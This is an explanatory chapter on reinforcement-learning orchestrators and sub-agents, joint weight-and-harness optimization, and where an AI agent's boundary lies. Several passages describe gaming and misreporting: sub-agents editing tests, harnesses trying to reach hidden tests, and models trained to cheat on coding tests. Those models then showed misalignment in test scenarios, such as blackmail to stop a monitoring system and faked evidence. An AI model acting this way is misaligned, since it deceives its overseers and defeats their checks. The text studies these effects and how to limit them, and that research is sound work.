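A developer can split a long task among several model instances, each with its own context window, instead of having one model summarize the task to fit its window. The model that divides the task is the orchestrator, and the instances that receive the parts are its sub-agents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to train its model Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator. The Orchestration Traces survey calls this the clearest public example of such training in its collection.

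### How Kimi K2.5 delegates

According to the *Kimi K2.5* technical report (2026), the orchestrator can search the web, open pages and run code itself. It can also delegate, using one tool to create a sub-agent from a name and instructions describing its role, and another to give a sub-agent a task. It can start many tasks at once. Each sub-agent works in a separate context and returns a single message when it is done, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read everything the sub-agent read.

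In one demonstration, a user supplied 32 videos of *Black Myth: Wukong* gameplay, 24 hours in total, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator created a sub-agent for each video. These sub-agents extracted frames, studied them and saved their findings in files. The orchestrator then read the files, created nine more sub-agents to cut short clips, and built the page.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the launch announcement, gives the maximum size of such a swarm as 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

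### What the training rewards and what it updates

Moonshot calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). Only the orchestrator's weights change during training. The sub-agents run on fixed intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. Moonshot starts with small sub-agents to save computation and switches to larger ones later. Moonshot doesn't say in its report how close the checkpoints are to the orchestrator's own weights.

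Moonshot says it freezes the sub-agents because training them together with the orchestrator tends to be unstable, and because the final result is a poor guide to how well each sub-agent did. The team can reach a correct answer despite one sub-agent's blunder, or a wrong one even though some sub-agents did well.

The training program therefore treats a sub-agent's message as an observation from the environment, like a passage from a search engine. If the orchestrator writes 2,000 tokens and three sub-agents write 6,000 each, only the orchestrator's 2,000 of the 20,000 tokens enter the loss. The update on those tokens is close to the one worked out by hand for the coding agent, except that it ignores tokens whose probability has shifted too far since the attempt.

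The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. Moonshot added r_parallel, a reward for creating sub-agents, because orchestrators in training often end up doing everything themselves. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating sub-agents that have nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the final result affects the reward.

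A limit on "critical steps" also encourages the orchestrator to divide the work sensibly. At each stage, Moonshot counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 20, 30 and 40 steps, and one more to write the answer, the count is 1 + 40 + 1 = 42, although the system took 92 steps in total. Splitting the longest job into two parallel halves lowers the count to 32, but adding a sub-agent that repeats another's search doesn't lower it.

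The training prompts contain tasks that are hard for a single agent to finish within the limits, but no instructions to work in parallel.

### Results against a single agent

*Kimi K2.5* compares the swarm with the same model working alone on two public search benchmarks and one of Moonshot's own. The scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
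| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The gain on BrowseComp looks inflated because the single agent in the table failed any task that overflowed its context. The single agent scored 74.9% when the harness instead discarded the history at a certain length and let it continue. The swarm's lead is then 3.5 points, apparently from one run each. None of the comparisons includes an orchestrator without PARL, so they measure the benefit of having a swarm more than the benefit of training one.

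The evidence on speed is stronger. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and its lead grew as the target score rose. Moonshot AI also claims that the swarm cut running time by 80% in internal tests. These figures measure waiting time, and a swarm can finish sooner while doing more total work.

Moonshot's orchestrator, Kimi K2.5, did less well with other companies' sub-agents. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had ten models direct sub-agents from the same pool without using tools or answering directly themselves. Kimi kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. Kimi's average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 50.5% for GPT-5.4 and about 40% for three other open models. Part of what Kimi learned through PARL may depend on the sub-agents and harness used in training.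 But Gao and colleagues didn't test Kimi with its usual sub-agents, so a general weakness on these tasks could also explain the score.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* raises the swarm's maximum to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. The Orchestration Traces survey treats these figures as a description of the product, not as evidence about training, and adds that K2.6 came with a preview of coordination between agents from different vendors. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, up from about one trillion in K2.5, and a context window of a million tokens, up from the 256,000 used to test K2.5. The longer window may reduce the need to split tasks, since one reason to use a swarm is to keep each context short.

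### Where the three candidates put a sub-agent

If the agent is whatever the gradient changes, the orchestrator is the agent, and its sub-agents are part of the environment, along with the web pages they read. PARL's equations fit this description. The sub-agents run on a fixed checkpoint, so their text, like the search engine's passages, adds nothing to the gradient.

A boundary between the orchestrator and its sub-agents seems odd when the two models are so alike. If the sub-agents' checkpoint is only a few hundred updates older than the orchestrator, the two would probably write much the same thing given the same text. The search agent's mask followed a real difference between a language model and a search engine, but here the mask may follow little more than which copy the training program updates.

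The sub-agents can also take most of the actions. In the BrowseComp tests, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, while each sub-agent could take 100. With ten sub-agents, the supposed environment could carry out up to 1,000 searches and other actions for the agent.

The criterion also gives a different answer once training ends. Moonshot describes the sub-agents in its tests as based on K2.5, so the orchestrator and the sub-agents in the finished product both seem to run on weights that training changed. That puts the sub-agents inside the boundary, even though the division of labour is the same as before.

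A defender of the gradient criterion could reply that an environment can contain other agents, as in chess. On this view, the criterion identifies what is learning, and PARL trains the orchestrator to delegate, not to search the web. That is a reasonable account of the training, but we can no longer use it to determine where the system that acts on the user's request ends.

During PARL, drawing the agent's boundary around the policy gives nearly the same result as drawing it around the weights, because only the orchestrator's choices are reinforced. Counting policies by their instructions and contexts would instead make each sub-agent a separate decision-maker, trained or not. A boundary around the whole system includes the orchestrator and all its sub-agents. That fits r_perf, which scores their joint result, but it fits r_parallel less well, because the orchestrator earns that reward by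 creating sub-agents, whatever the team achieves.

Other developers train the helper and freeze the model it serves. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a search helper that finds documents for a frozen model, such as Claude, which then answers the question. By the gradient criterion, the search helper is the agent, and the answering model is part of its environment. It is hard to believe that the boundary of the agent a user deals with depends on which of the two the developer trained.

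The choice also affects what penalties can change. Suppose a sub-agent makes a coding task succeed by editing the tests. PARL would reinforce the instructions that led to this, even if they were only to make the tests pass. If a developer catches the cheating and gives the attempt a low reward, the orchestrator may learn to word its instructions differently, but the frozen sub-agent won't change. A safety test that covers only the orchestrator's text could miss the cheating.

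### One reward for several actors

Moonshot froze the sub-agents partly to avoid the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out whose actions earned a reward. Suppose three sub-agents each do their part correctly 90% of the time, independently of one another, and the task succeeds only if all three do. The task then succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9³). When it fails, each sub-agent has about a 37% chance of having made a mistake (0.1/0.271). If training penalized all three after every failure, about 63% of the penalties would fall on sub-agents that had done their part correctly. With ten sub-agents, the figure would be about 85%.

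On average, a shared reward still favors sub-agents that do their part correctly. The team succeeds 81% of the time when a given sub-agent does its part correctly, and never when it doesn't. But the reward is noisy, and the noise increases with team size, so larger teams need more training attempts to learn the same behavior.

Freezing the sub-agents spares them undeserved penalties, but the orchestrator still receives some. In this example, a perfect division of the task fails 27% of the time, and each failure makes the orchestrator a little less likely to divide a task that way again. But the failure rate stays constant as long as the sub-agents' checkpoint doesn't change. If the sub-agents were learning too, a division of labour that worked well last week might work badly today.

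A more precise method is to compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. In *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, the search helper's reward is the frozen model's accuracy with the helper's documents minus its accuracy with documents from a basic search. If the frozen model would have answered correctly anyway, the helper gets no credit. Such comparisons are harder to make for every message in a conversation between agents. The Orchestration Traces survey collected 84 works up to May 2026 and found only one that explicitly estimates how much difference a single message made.

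Communication between agents is another reason to keep a team reward despite the noise. In *s³* (2026), agents shared one reward and could write to each other. A useful message often helps only the agent that reads it, so with separate rewards the sender might gain little by writing it. A shared reward like this also leads the procedure of Kenton and colleagues to merge several agents into one.

### Shared weights and separate weights

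Developers who don't freeze the sub-agents can train one set of weights for every role or a separate set for each. With shared weights, the sub-agents' text belongs in the loss, as the invented tool responses do in EnvACE. All 20,000 tokens in the earlier example would count toward the loss instead of 2,000, and the gradient criterion would no longer exclude the sub-agents.

Fu and colleagues trained players of Werewolves, a party game in which a few hidden werewolves try to eliminate the villagers before the villagers find them out. One version used a single shared policy, and the other used several separately trained policies. Their software, AgentJet, can switch between the two without changing the game or its reward rules. Someone who counts agents by sets of weights would count one agent in the first version and several in the second, although both have the same number of players with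 the same stakes.

Games with opposing sides raise a further difficulty for treating the weights as the agent. Suppose one set of weights plays both the werewolves and the villagers, and the winning side gets +1 and the losing side −1. The two rewards add up to zero, so no update can raise the total that the weights receive. Training still changes the weights, because each side's moves get credit for that side's result, and the model gets better at playing each role against a given opponent. It makes sense to say that the policy in the werewolf role is trying to win, but not that the weights as a whole are, because they play both the winning and the losing side in every game.

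A team of agents can also exist only during training. Fu and colleagues describe a translation workflow in which agents propose, review and modify a text, and they use it to train a single model that can then work without the other agents. The reward depends on the team's work, but a developer may release only that model.

In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own weights and used no orchestrator. In their main experiment, three agents called the Logger, the Miner and the Smith try to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. Before each turn, every agent bids for the right to act. The highest bidder then instructs a frozen controller that moves the character, so here too a trained model directs a frozen one.

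The bids also divide the credit. An agent that wins a turn with bid b keeps 1 − b of the value it receives and passes the rest back to the agent that acted before it. A higher bid therefore makes an agent more likely to act but leaves it a smaller share. Suppose the Logger, the Miner and the Smith act in that order with bids of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and only the Smith's action earns a reward, of 1. The Smith keeps 0.2 and passes back 0.8. The Miner keeps 0.4 of that and passes back 0.4. The Logger keeps 0.16, and the remaining 0.24 goes to nobody.

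To teach the agents when to bid high, the training program sometimes returns to an earlier moment and lets the runner-up act instead. It then compares the outcomes of the two versions of the game and makes the better bid more likely.

On 32 new Minecraft worlds, the trained swarm earned an average reward of 41.5, compared with 20.3 for a single model trained with the same amount of computation. A version in which the three specialists took turns in a fixed order reached only about 15 in training. When Xu and colleagues kept the bidding but divided the credit at random, the reward was about 31, compared with 42 for the full method. Both how the swarm chooses who acts and how it divides credit therefore seem to matter.

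They also combined trained and untrained versions of the two skills:

| Bidding | Actions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 15.4 |
| Trained | Untrained | 21.5 |
| Untrained | Trained | 27.2 |
| Trained | Trained | 41.5 |

Trained bidding alone added 6.1 points and trained actions alone added 11.8, but together they added 26.1, which is 8.2 more than the sum of the separate gains. The standard errors are between 4 and 6 points, so the size of this surplus is uncertain. If it is real, training also improved how well the agents' decisions about whose turn it is fit their skills. No single agent has that property, which is a reason to treat the system as the unit. There are still three agents under the gradient criterion, because the training program updates each set of weights separately, using only the actions and bids that those weights produced.

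Agents can also coordinate when nobody intended them to be a team. Suppose many instances of one model were meant to work in isolation during a test but started messaging each other. Their developer might have trained them as a team or one at a time. Sharing information could still be useful to instances trained separately, so we couldn't tell from the messages alone which unit the training had optimized.

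## Weights and harness optimized together

In the cases so far, training changed the weights but not the harness's code, so the harness could count as part of the conditions in which the agent learned. In 2026, several research groups began to optimize both in the same run. If the agent is whatever training optimizes, these runs are the strongest case for saying that the agent is the whole system. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's state as a pair, the weights and the harness.

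Developers improve a harness by having another model write changed versions of the program and keeping the versions that score well. They can't use gradient updates, because code has no gradient.

### Taking turns

WHALE, a method from Kim and colleagues, alternates between two phases. In the first, the harness stays fixed while the model trains on its own successful attempts. In the second, the weights stay fixed while a search method called Meta-Harness looks for a better harness. In each of six rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 reads the code, scores and attempt records of the harnesses tried so far and writes three new harnesses. The small model under training then attempts 256 tasks in each. After the six rounds, weight training resumes in the highest-scoring harness.

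The search can rewrite the instructions, the format of tool inputs and outputs, the feedback after a tool call and the number of turns, but not the tasks or the grader. For questions that require a search engine, one cycle takes roughly 90,000 attempts to train the weights and 6 × 3 × 256 = 4,608 to search for a harness. The main run had six such cycles.

Kim and colleagues compared WHALE with optimizing one part alone and with a version that could change only the prompts. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

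| What changed | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| Weights only | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| Weights and prompts | 35.3 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
| Weights and harness | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

WHALE beat the single-component methods by 7.67 to 24.38 points. The largest lead was in mathematics, where harness search alone achieved almost nothing. WHALE beat the better single-component method in each domain by 7.67 to 10.05 points.

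In mathematics, the model had to learn to finish sooner before changes to the harness could help much. The untrained model usually kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens, so the grader found no answer to check. Harness search added limits on response length and a final step for recovering an answer, but after 46,080 attempts it had raised the share of responses with a readable answer by only 0.63 points. In WHALE, the first search came after a short period of weight training and raised that share by 3.54 points with a tenth as many attempts.

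In the search task, the harness limited performance more than the weights did. The original harness returned one passage of at most 200 tokens and ended the attempt after two turns. Harness search raised the share of attempts that retrieved a passage containing the answer from 27% to 61%, and it matched the best accuracy of weight training with about 6% as many attempts. But a competent engineer would probably have allowed more than two turns from the start, so part of WHALE's lead over weight training may come from the restrictive harness that the weights-only model had to use.

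A comparison of schedules avoids this problem. In another run, Kim and colleagues used the full weight-training budget first and then the full harness-search budget. This run also optimized both parts, but it scored 43.0% on the search questions and 15.6% in mathematics, 5.3 and 9.2 points below WHALE. They think a long phase fits one part too closely to a version of the other that is about to change. Shorter periods of weight training worked better still, reaching 50.1% and 28.3%.

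All these scores come from the point in each run that did best on the test questions, so they are probably somewhat too high, and the mathematics test has only 60 problems. Still, the best harness clearly depends on the weights, and the most useful weight update depends on the harness.

### Many harnesses at once

With WHALE, each new harness replaces the previous one for all further training. *CoHARL* keeps up to eight harnesses in use and trains one policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, across all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this makes the model's experience change less abruptly.

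At each step, a scheduler chooses which harnesses to use. It favours those that have done well given the difficulty of their tasks, and makes sure new ones are tried. The model then makes four attempts at each of 12 software tasks, with all four attempts at a task in the same harness. The training program computes advantages within each group of four and updates the shared weights. Every few steps, Claude Opus 4.7 reads one harness's code and summaries of the model's successes and failures in it, then rewrites some of the code. If the new version passes certain checks, it joins the others at the next step. Older versions that perform badly can drop out.

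As in the coding agent's update, whatever a harness adds equally to every attempt in a group cancels out, so the weights get no credit for running in a better harness. The scheduler uses the differences between harnesses to decide which to run more often. The same attempts therefore improve both the weights and the harness, but through separate procedures.

Chen and colleagues tested the result on 110 SWE-rebench tasks, which require fixing real software bugs, with three attempts at each. They then tested the same systems on SWE-bench Verified without further training. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

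| What changed | SWE-rebench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.3 | 44.2 |
| Weights only | 20.3 | 49.8 |
| Harness only | 21.2 | 52.0 |
| Weights and harness | 27.6 | 59.8 |

On SWE-rebench, weight training alone added 3.0 points, harness search alone added 3.9, and optimizing both added 10.3. The joint gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains by 3.4 points, or about 11 of the 330 attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the excess was 2.2 points. If these figures are right, two independent improvements would account for about two thirds or more of the joint gain. The figures come from single training runs, so the excess may not be real.

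Chen and colleagues compared different schedules in shorter runs of 30 steps. The full method solved 28 of the 110 tasks, and a run that finished its harness search before training solved 25. A run that trained in the original harness solved 22, and one that repeatedly replaced a single harness solved 21. The last schedule resembles WHALE, so its poor result is a little surprising. But Chen and colleagues don't present it as a reproduction, and the scores differ by only a few tasks.

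Optimizing the harness also makes a new kind of cheating possible, because a rewritten harness could show the model the hidden tests that will grade its work. In a separate search with frozen weights, an automatic check rejected all six proposed harnesses because their code tried to restore access to those tests. Chen and colleagues found no such access in the five new harnesses of their main run. If a harness with that access had passed the check, its code would have raised the reward without any change to the weights.

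### When the parts stop fitting

In WHALE and *CoHARL*, the model that rewrites the harness doesn't learn from the results. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trains this model too. One language model, the Engineer, writes a harness, and another, the Solver, attempts a task in it. Both receive the same reward. Each trains only on the tokens it generated, and no gradient passes through the harness.

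On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the Solver and Engineer trained together succeeded 97.0% of the time. Training only the Solver gave 89.5%, and training only the Engineer gave 80.5%. When a frozen Engineer kept writing new harnesses while the Solver trained, the success rate was 90.5%. The basic version of joint training, in which only the shared reward coordinated the two models, reached just 88.5%. Reaching 97.0% required four further changes, such as giving the Solver three updates for every two that the Engineer received.

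Joint training can also go badly wrong. In a run that alternated long phases for the two models, success rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5% over three more stages. To find out why, Wu and colleagues tested an earlier and a later version of the Solver, each with and without the same harness. The earlier version succeeded on 82.5% of tasks without the harness and 78.5% with it. The later version succeeded on 48.0% without it and 31.0% with it. Success with the harness therefore fell by 47.5 points, of which 34.5 came from the Solver's own decline and 13.0 came from the harness reducing the later version's success more than the earlier version's.

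One failure came from a programming error in the harness, on a task where the Solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The harness looked up the last action under the wrong name, so it never recorded that the sponge was clean and kept prompting the Solver to clean it again. The earlier Solver still finished in 14 turns. The later one looped until it reached the 50-turn limit, although it also needed only 14 turns without the harness. Both Solvers ran with the same error, so its effect depended on their weights.

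In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to imitate successful attempts, mostly by a stronger model, can make it perform worse in harnesses optimized for it. They first optimized harnesses for a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on seven office and software tasks, which raised its average success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 93.6% in the same harnesses, so they trained Qwen on successful attempts that came mostly from Gemini. Qwen's success rate fell to 63.1%, and it did worse on all seven tasks. In the original harnesses, the same kind of training raised its success rate from 29.2% to 35.5%.

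On a payroll task, the imitating model found the right answer but never submitted it. The harness called for one check of the output before finishing. The original model did this and stopped after 14 to 20 steps, while the imitator viewed the same output 29 times and was still running after 78 steps. According to Yu and colleagues, the imitator had copied Gemini's way of planning without being able to carry it out, and no longer suited a harness built around its own habits. They got better results by having Gemini rewrite only the turn where one of Qwen's own attempts had gone wrong. Training on these corrections gave 79.7%.

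A simpler explanation may account for part of this. Planning failures also became much more common in the original harnesses, so imitation seems to have damaged planning regardless of the harness. If it spoiled one in five attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, a success rate of 78.0% would fall to 62.4%. A rate of 29.2% would fall by only 5.8 points, which new knowledge could more than offset. The same damage would then look like a loss of fit only because the success rate was higher to begin with in the better harness.

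Qi and colleagues give more direct evidence that harness changes must suit the current weights. After each round of training, their method tests a proposed harness with the updated model before adopting it. Of 44 proposals, all based on records of the model's attempts, 17 lowered the score. Rejecting those 17 gave a final accuracy of 45.3% on one benchmark, compared with 40.7% when the method adopted proposals untested.

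### Moving one part without the other

If the weights and harness had become inseparable, neither should be much use without the other. Wu and colleagues tested this by combining Solvers and harnesses saved at different stages of their successful run:

| Harness | Earlier Solver | Later Solver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| From before training | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| Earlier | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Later | 95.0 | 96.5 |

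The later Solver loses only 5 points without any learned harness, and the later harness adds as much for the earlier Solver as for the later one. The Solver and harness that developed together score highest, but only 1.5 points above the mixed pairs. These Solvers had trained with similar harnesses, so the result doesn't show how they would do in a completely unfamiliar one.

A harness optimized for one model can also help another. Gemini's success rate rose from 84.4% to 93.6% in the harnesses that Yu and colleagues had optimized for Qwen. But Gemini had proposed the changes to those harnesses, which may have made them unusually easy for it to use.

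The evidence about moving trained weights into other harnesses is weaker. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much of their policy's gain remains in a common harness, but in one archived run they tested the policy every ten steps on 32 tasks in the same baseline harness. It solved 8, 6, 8 and then 1. The policy may have come to depend on newer harnesses, or the training may have gone wrong, and they don't draw a conclusion.

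Differences between harnesses can also matter far more than they did for the Solver, as with Mu and colleagues' reversed fields and GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. Weights can therefore keep or lose most of what they learned, depending on the harness and probably on how varied the training was.

### From joint optimization to one agent

The results give good reason to treat the system as the unit of performance, because how good a harness is depends on which weights run in it. It doesn't follow that the weights and harness form one agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy also depends on the environment, but the environment isn't part of the agent. The maze in which a mouse learns doesn't become part of the mouse, even if a developer redesigns the maze during training to help the mouse find the cheese.

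The training objective doesn't always treat the deployed weights and harness as a unit either. Chen and colleagues want a final pair that succeeds as often as possible, but they train the weights on whatever mixture of harnesses the scheduler selects. Suppose the scheduler uses two harnesses, A and B, equally often. One policy succeeds 60% of the time in A and 20% in B, while another succeeds 50% of the time in both. Training on the mixture favours the second policy, which averages 50% against the first's 40%, but the best pair to deploy is the first policy in A.

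The training reward in *CoHARL* also differs from success at the task. It gives partial credit when some tests pass, adds small bonuses for habits such as running a test after an edit, and subtracts a little for very long attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't assume that either the mixture or this modified reward has the same optimum as the deployment objective.

Even "the weights" is less definite than it sounds. *CoHARL* uses LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. In each layer that has one, the model uses

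W′ = W + BA

where W is a frozen matrix of the original weights and B and A are two narrow matrices that training changes. The rank is the width of B, which is 32 here. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

If the agent is only what the gradient changes, it is the adapter, which can't produce a word by itself. It is sensible to include the original weights, since they and the adapter work as one network. Yu and colleagues merged their adapters into the original weights after training, so the finished model had no separate adapter. But if a frozen part belongs to the agent because the trained part can't work without it, the same argument could be made for the harness, since the model can't open a file without one. The harness is still less closely connected to the model than the adapter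 is, because it affects the model only through text, while the adapter takes part in the computation of every token.

Adapters also make it harder to count agents. Chen and colleagues describe another method, HarnessForge, which gives each harness its own adapter. If each adapter counts as one agent, HarnessForge produces one agent per harness, while *CoHARL* produces a single agent with up to eight harnesses.

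In *JoMoHa*, gradient updates change both the Engineer and the Solver, but Wu and colleagues evaluate the Solver with a harness that the Engineer has already written. By the gradient criterion, the Engineer is half of what training optimized, yet it can be switched off before the system attempts a new task.

Work on tools gives the clearest reason not to treat everything that gets optimized as part of the agent. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) optimizes tools while keeping the agents that use them fixed. A coding agent reads records of past attempts and edits the tools' descriptions and sometimes their code. For example, one tool returned a phone line's data usage and plan limit to a customer service agent. A better version could also return the amount left. Edits of this kind raised success on the phone company's tasks by 7.25 points.

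Ravichandran and colleagues use two versions of the problem. In one, the tools run on an outside server that many agents share, so they belong to the environment, and the aim is to help all of those agents. In the other, the tools are in the code of one agent's harness, and the aim is to help that agent. The same method edits the same kind of object in both cases. A developer could move a function from the harness to a server without changing what the model sees, and the function would become part of the environment instead of the agent.

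This boundary is reasonable for their purpose, because the provider of a shared tool usually can't change the agents that call it. It reflects who maintains the code and who else uses it. In the shared version, the optimized part is outside the agent by definition, so something can be optimized for reward without being part of the agent.

A defender of the system view could require that a part be optimized for one agent. That would include a harness tuned to one model and exclude a tool that serves thousands of agents. This criterion is better, but it makes membership depend on the developer's aim. Qwen's harnesses also worked well for Gemini, and it would be odd if they stopped being part of one agent and became shared equipment when a second model started using them.

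### Whether agency has to come from inside

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) argue in *Critique of Agent Model* that even a good harness can't supply genuine agency, which requires a system to have goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning inside itself. They call systems "agentic" if their competence lies in workflows that engineers built, and "agentive" if their capabilities arise from within. They argue that only agentive systems could act with real autonomy in the open world.

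A harness edit described by Chen and colleagues shows the appeal of this view. In one attempt at a software task, the model made the same search call 42 times. The edited harness counted repeated commands and warned the model when three of its last five calls were identical. In the new attempt, the model tried a different command after the warning but still didn't fix the bug. It is natural to say that the harness regulated the model because the model couldn't regulate itself. WHALE's best harness for search questions similarly gave the model a count of its remaining searches and instructions on when to answer.

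*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) takes a similar position. It links true agency to a persistent internal objective, which could survive changes in prompts and test conditions. The repetition check is in the harness, so it disappears when someone replaces that code. If it were in the weights, it might help the model in any harness.

The best reply is that "inside the system" already assumes a boundary. If the system is the model and harness together, the repetition check is inside it. Xing and colleagues can't mean that everything inside must have been trained together, because their proposed design includes a separately trained world model. *JoMoHa* and related methods also make it harder to distinguish capabilities that engineers built from those that arise within the system. JoMoHa's Engineer learns to write harnesses from the system's own successes and failures.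 In HASE, a method Chen and colleagues describe, the model that does the tasks also writes the changes to its harness. No person wrote the resulting code, though people designed the training.

Behaviour can also move from the harness into the model's weights, as in work that Yu and colleagues point to. For example, a model might learn to stop repeating itself after many warnings from a check in the harness, and the developer could then delete the check. If the system did the same things before and after, it is hard to see why it would count as an agent only after the change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) instead defines functional agency as the ability to generate actions, represent how they lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. This definition doesn't require all of these abilities to be in one network.

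Xing and colleagues are still right that an ability's location matters in practice, because an ability in the weights can go with them into other harnesses. But this is a difference of degree, which experimenters can measure by swapping harnesses. So far they have mostly measured task success rather than whether goals persist. A developer also cannot assume that testing the model alone will show what the system does. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls that assumption unsubstantiated, because a model in a scaffold differs from the bare model in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary.

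## Reward in one setting, changed behaviour in others

A model carries both the abilities and the bad habits in its weights into other harnesses. Each reward scores an attempt made under particular instructions, but the update changes weights that the model uses under all instructions. Turner notes in a footnote to *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* that a policy gradient makes certain outputs more likely in certain situations but generally affects how the network generalizes in every situation.

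### Two prompts and one set of weights

Suppose a model can either solve a coding problem honestly or cheat on its tests. The developer trains it under prompt A, and customers use it under prompt B. In the simplest version, three weights determine how often it cheats. The weight s matters under both prompts, a matters only under A, and b matters only under B:

log-odds of cheating under A = s + a

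log-odds of cheating under B = s + b

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of cheating and the chance of not cheating, so a log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance of cheating. If s = −2, a = 2 and b = 0 at the start, the model cheats 50% of the time under A and 12% of the time under B.

Cheating earns more reward under A, so training raises s + a. Each update raises s and a by the same amount, because a small change in either has the same effect on the log-odds. When the log-odds under A have risen from 0 to 4, which is a 98% chance of cheating, s has risen from −2 to 0. The log-odds under B have also risen from −2 to 0, so the model cheats half the time under a prompt that wasn't used in training.

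A real network has billions of weights, but the effect of one small update on another prompt has a similar form:

change in log p(y | B) ≈ step size × advantage × [∇ log p(z | A) · ∇ log p(y | B)]

Here z is an output that the model produced under A, and y is any output it might produce under B. The term in brackets measures how closely the two directions in weight space align. Training on z doesn't change the probability of y if the directions are at right angles, and lowers it if they point in opposite directions. The reward enters only through the advantage, so a developer can't tell from the reward how far a behaviour will spread.

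### Learning to cheat on coding tests

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its production coding environments also began cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety research. Researchers call the cheating reward hacking, and they call this kind of spread to other harmful behaviour emergent misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built an open version of the experiment. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect, and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pass those tests. The model could do this by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code, and the system prompt hinted at both tricks. As a control, they trained the same model in a version without these loopholes.

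The researchers then tested the models in situations that had nothing to do with passing coding tests. In one, the model learns from company emails that a monitoring system that can detect misalignment is about to be introduced, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In another, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. An automated auditor also ran 101 scenarios and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour. The overall score is the average of ten measures, one from each of the two situations and eight from the auditor, and a higher score is worse.

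The misalignment score rose at about the time the models began to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the models never learned to cheat. The rise was modest in this basic set-up. Without the blackmail test, which critics consider unrealistic, the average score rose from 0.265 before training to 0.298 after it.

In other runs, the developer told the model in the training prompt that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was "considered aligned behavior in this case". These models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to. The developer rewarded the same cheating as in the earlier runs, and a sentence or two of instructions determined how far the change in behaviour spread to other settings. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

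### Responses from one prompt, training under another

Jose and Stastny's inoculated models acted and were trained under the same prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instead took existing responses to an ordinary prompt x and trained the model on them as if they were responses to a different prompt x′, which asked for the bad behaviour. In one experiment, every solution in the training data worked only on the single test case shown in the problem, and x′ asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs.

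Wichers and colleagues then tested the model, Qwen-2-7B, under ordinary prompts. It cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained on the same data with the original prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, although all its training examples were cheats. They suggest that it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

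Wichers and colleagues propose a version for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes y under x and the training program then updates it on y under x′. The update would use

advantage × ∇ log p(y | x′), with y drawn from p(· | x)

In the coding agent's update, the gradient conditioned each token on the same text the model had seen when producing it. Here the policy under x acts and earns the reward, but the update reinforces the policy under x′. Unless the program reweights the samples, the update isn't the gradient of the success rate under either prompt. The developer relies on the shared weights to transfer the useful behaviour back to x without the cheating. This complicates identifying the agent with the policy that training optimizes, because the policy that acted is not the one that the program directly updates.

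In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest why a model can learn a behaviour in one setting without carrying it into others. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction makes Spanish answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

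The example with three weights shows how this could work. Suppose prompt A asks the model to cheat, so a = 5 and the model already cheats 95% of the time. The log-odds of cheating under A then only have to rise from 3 to 4, and s rises by 0.5 instead of 2. Under B, the chance of cheating rises from 12% to 18% instead of to 50%.

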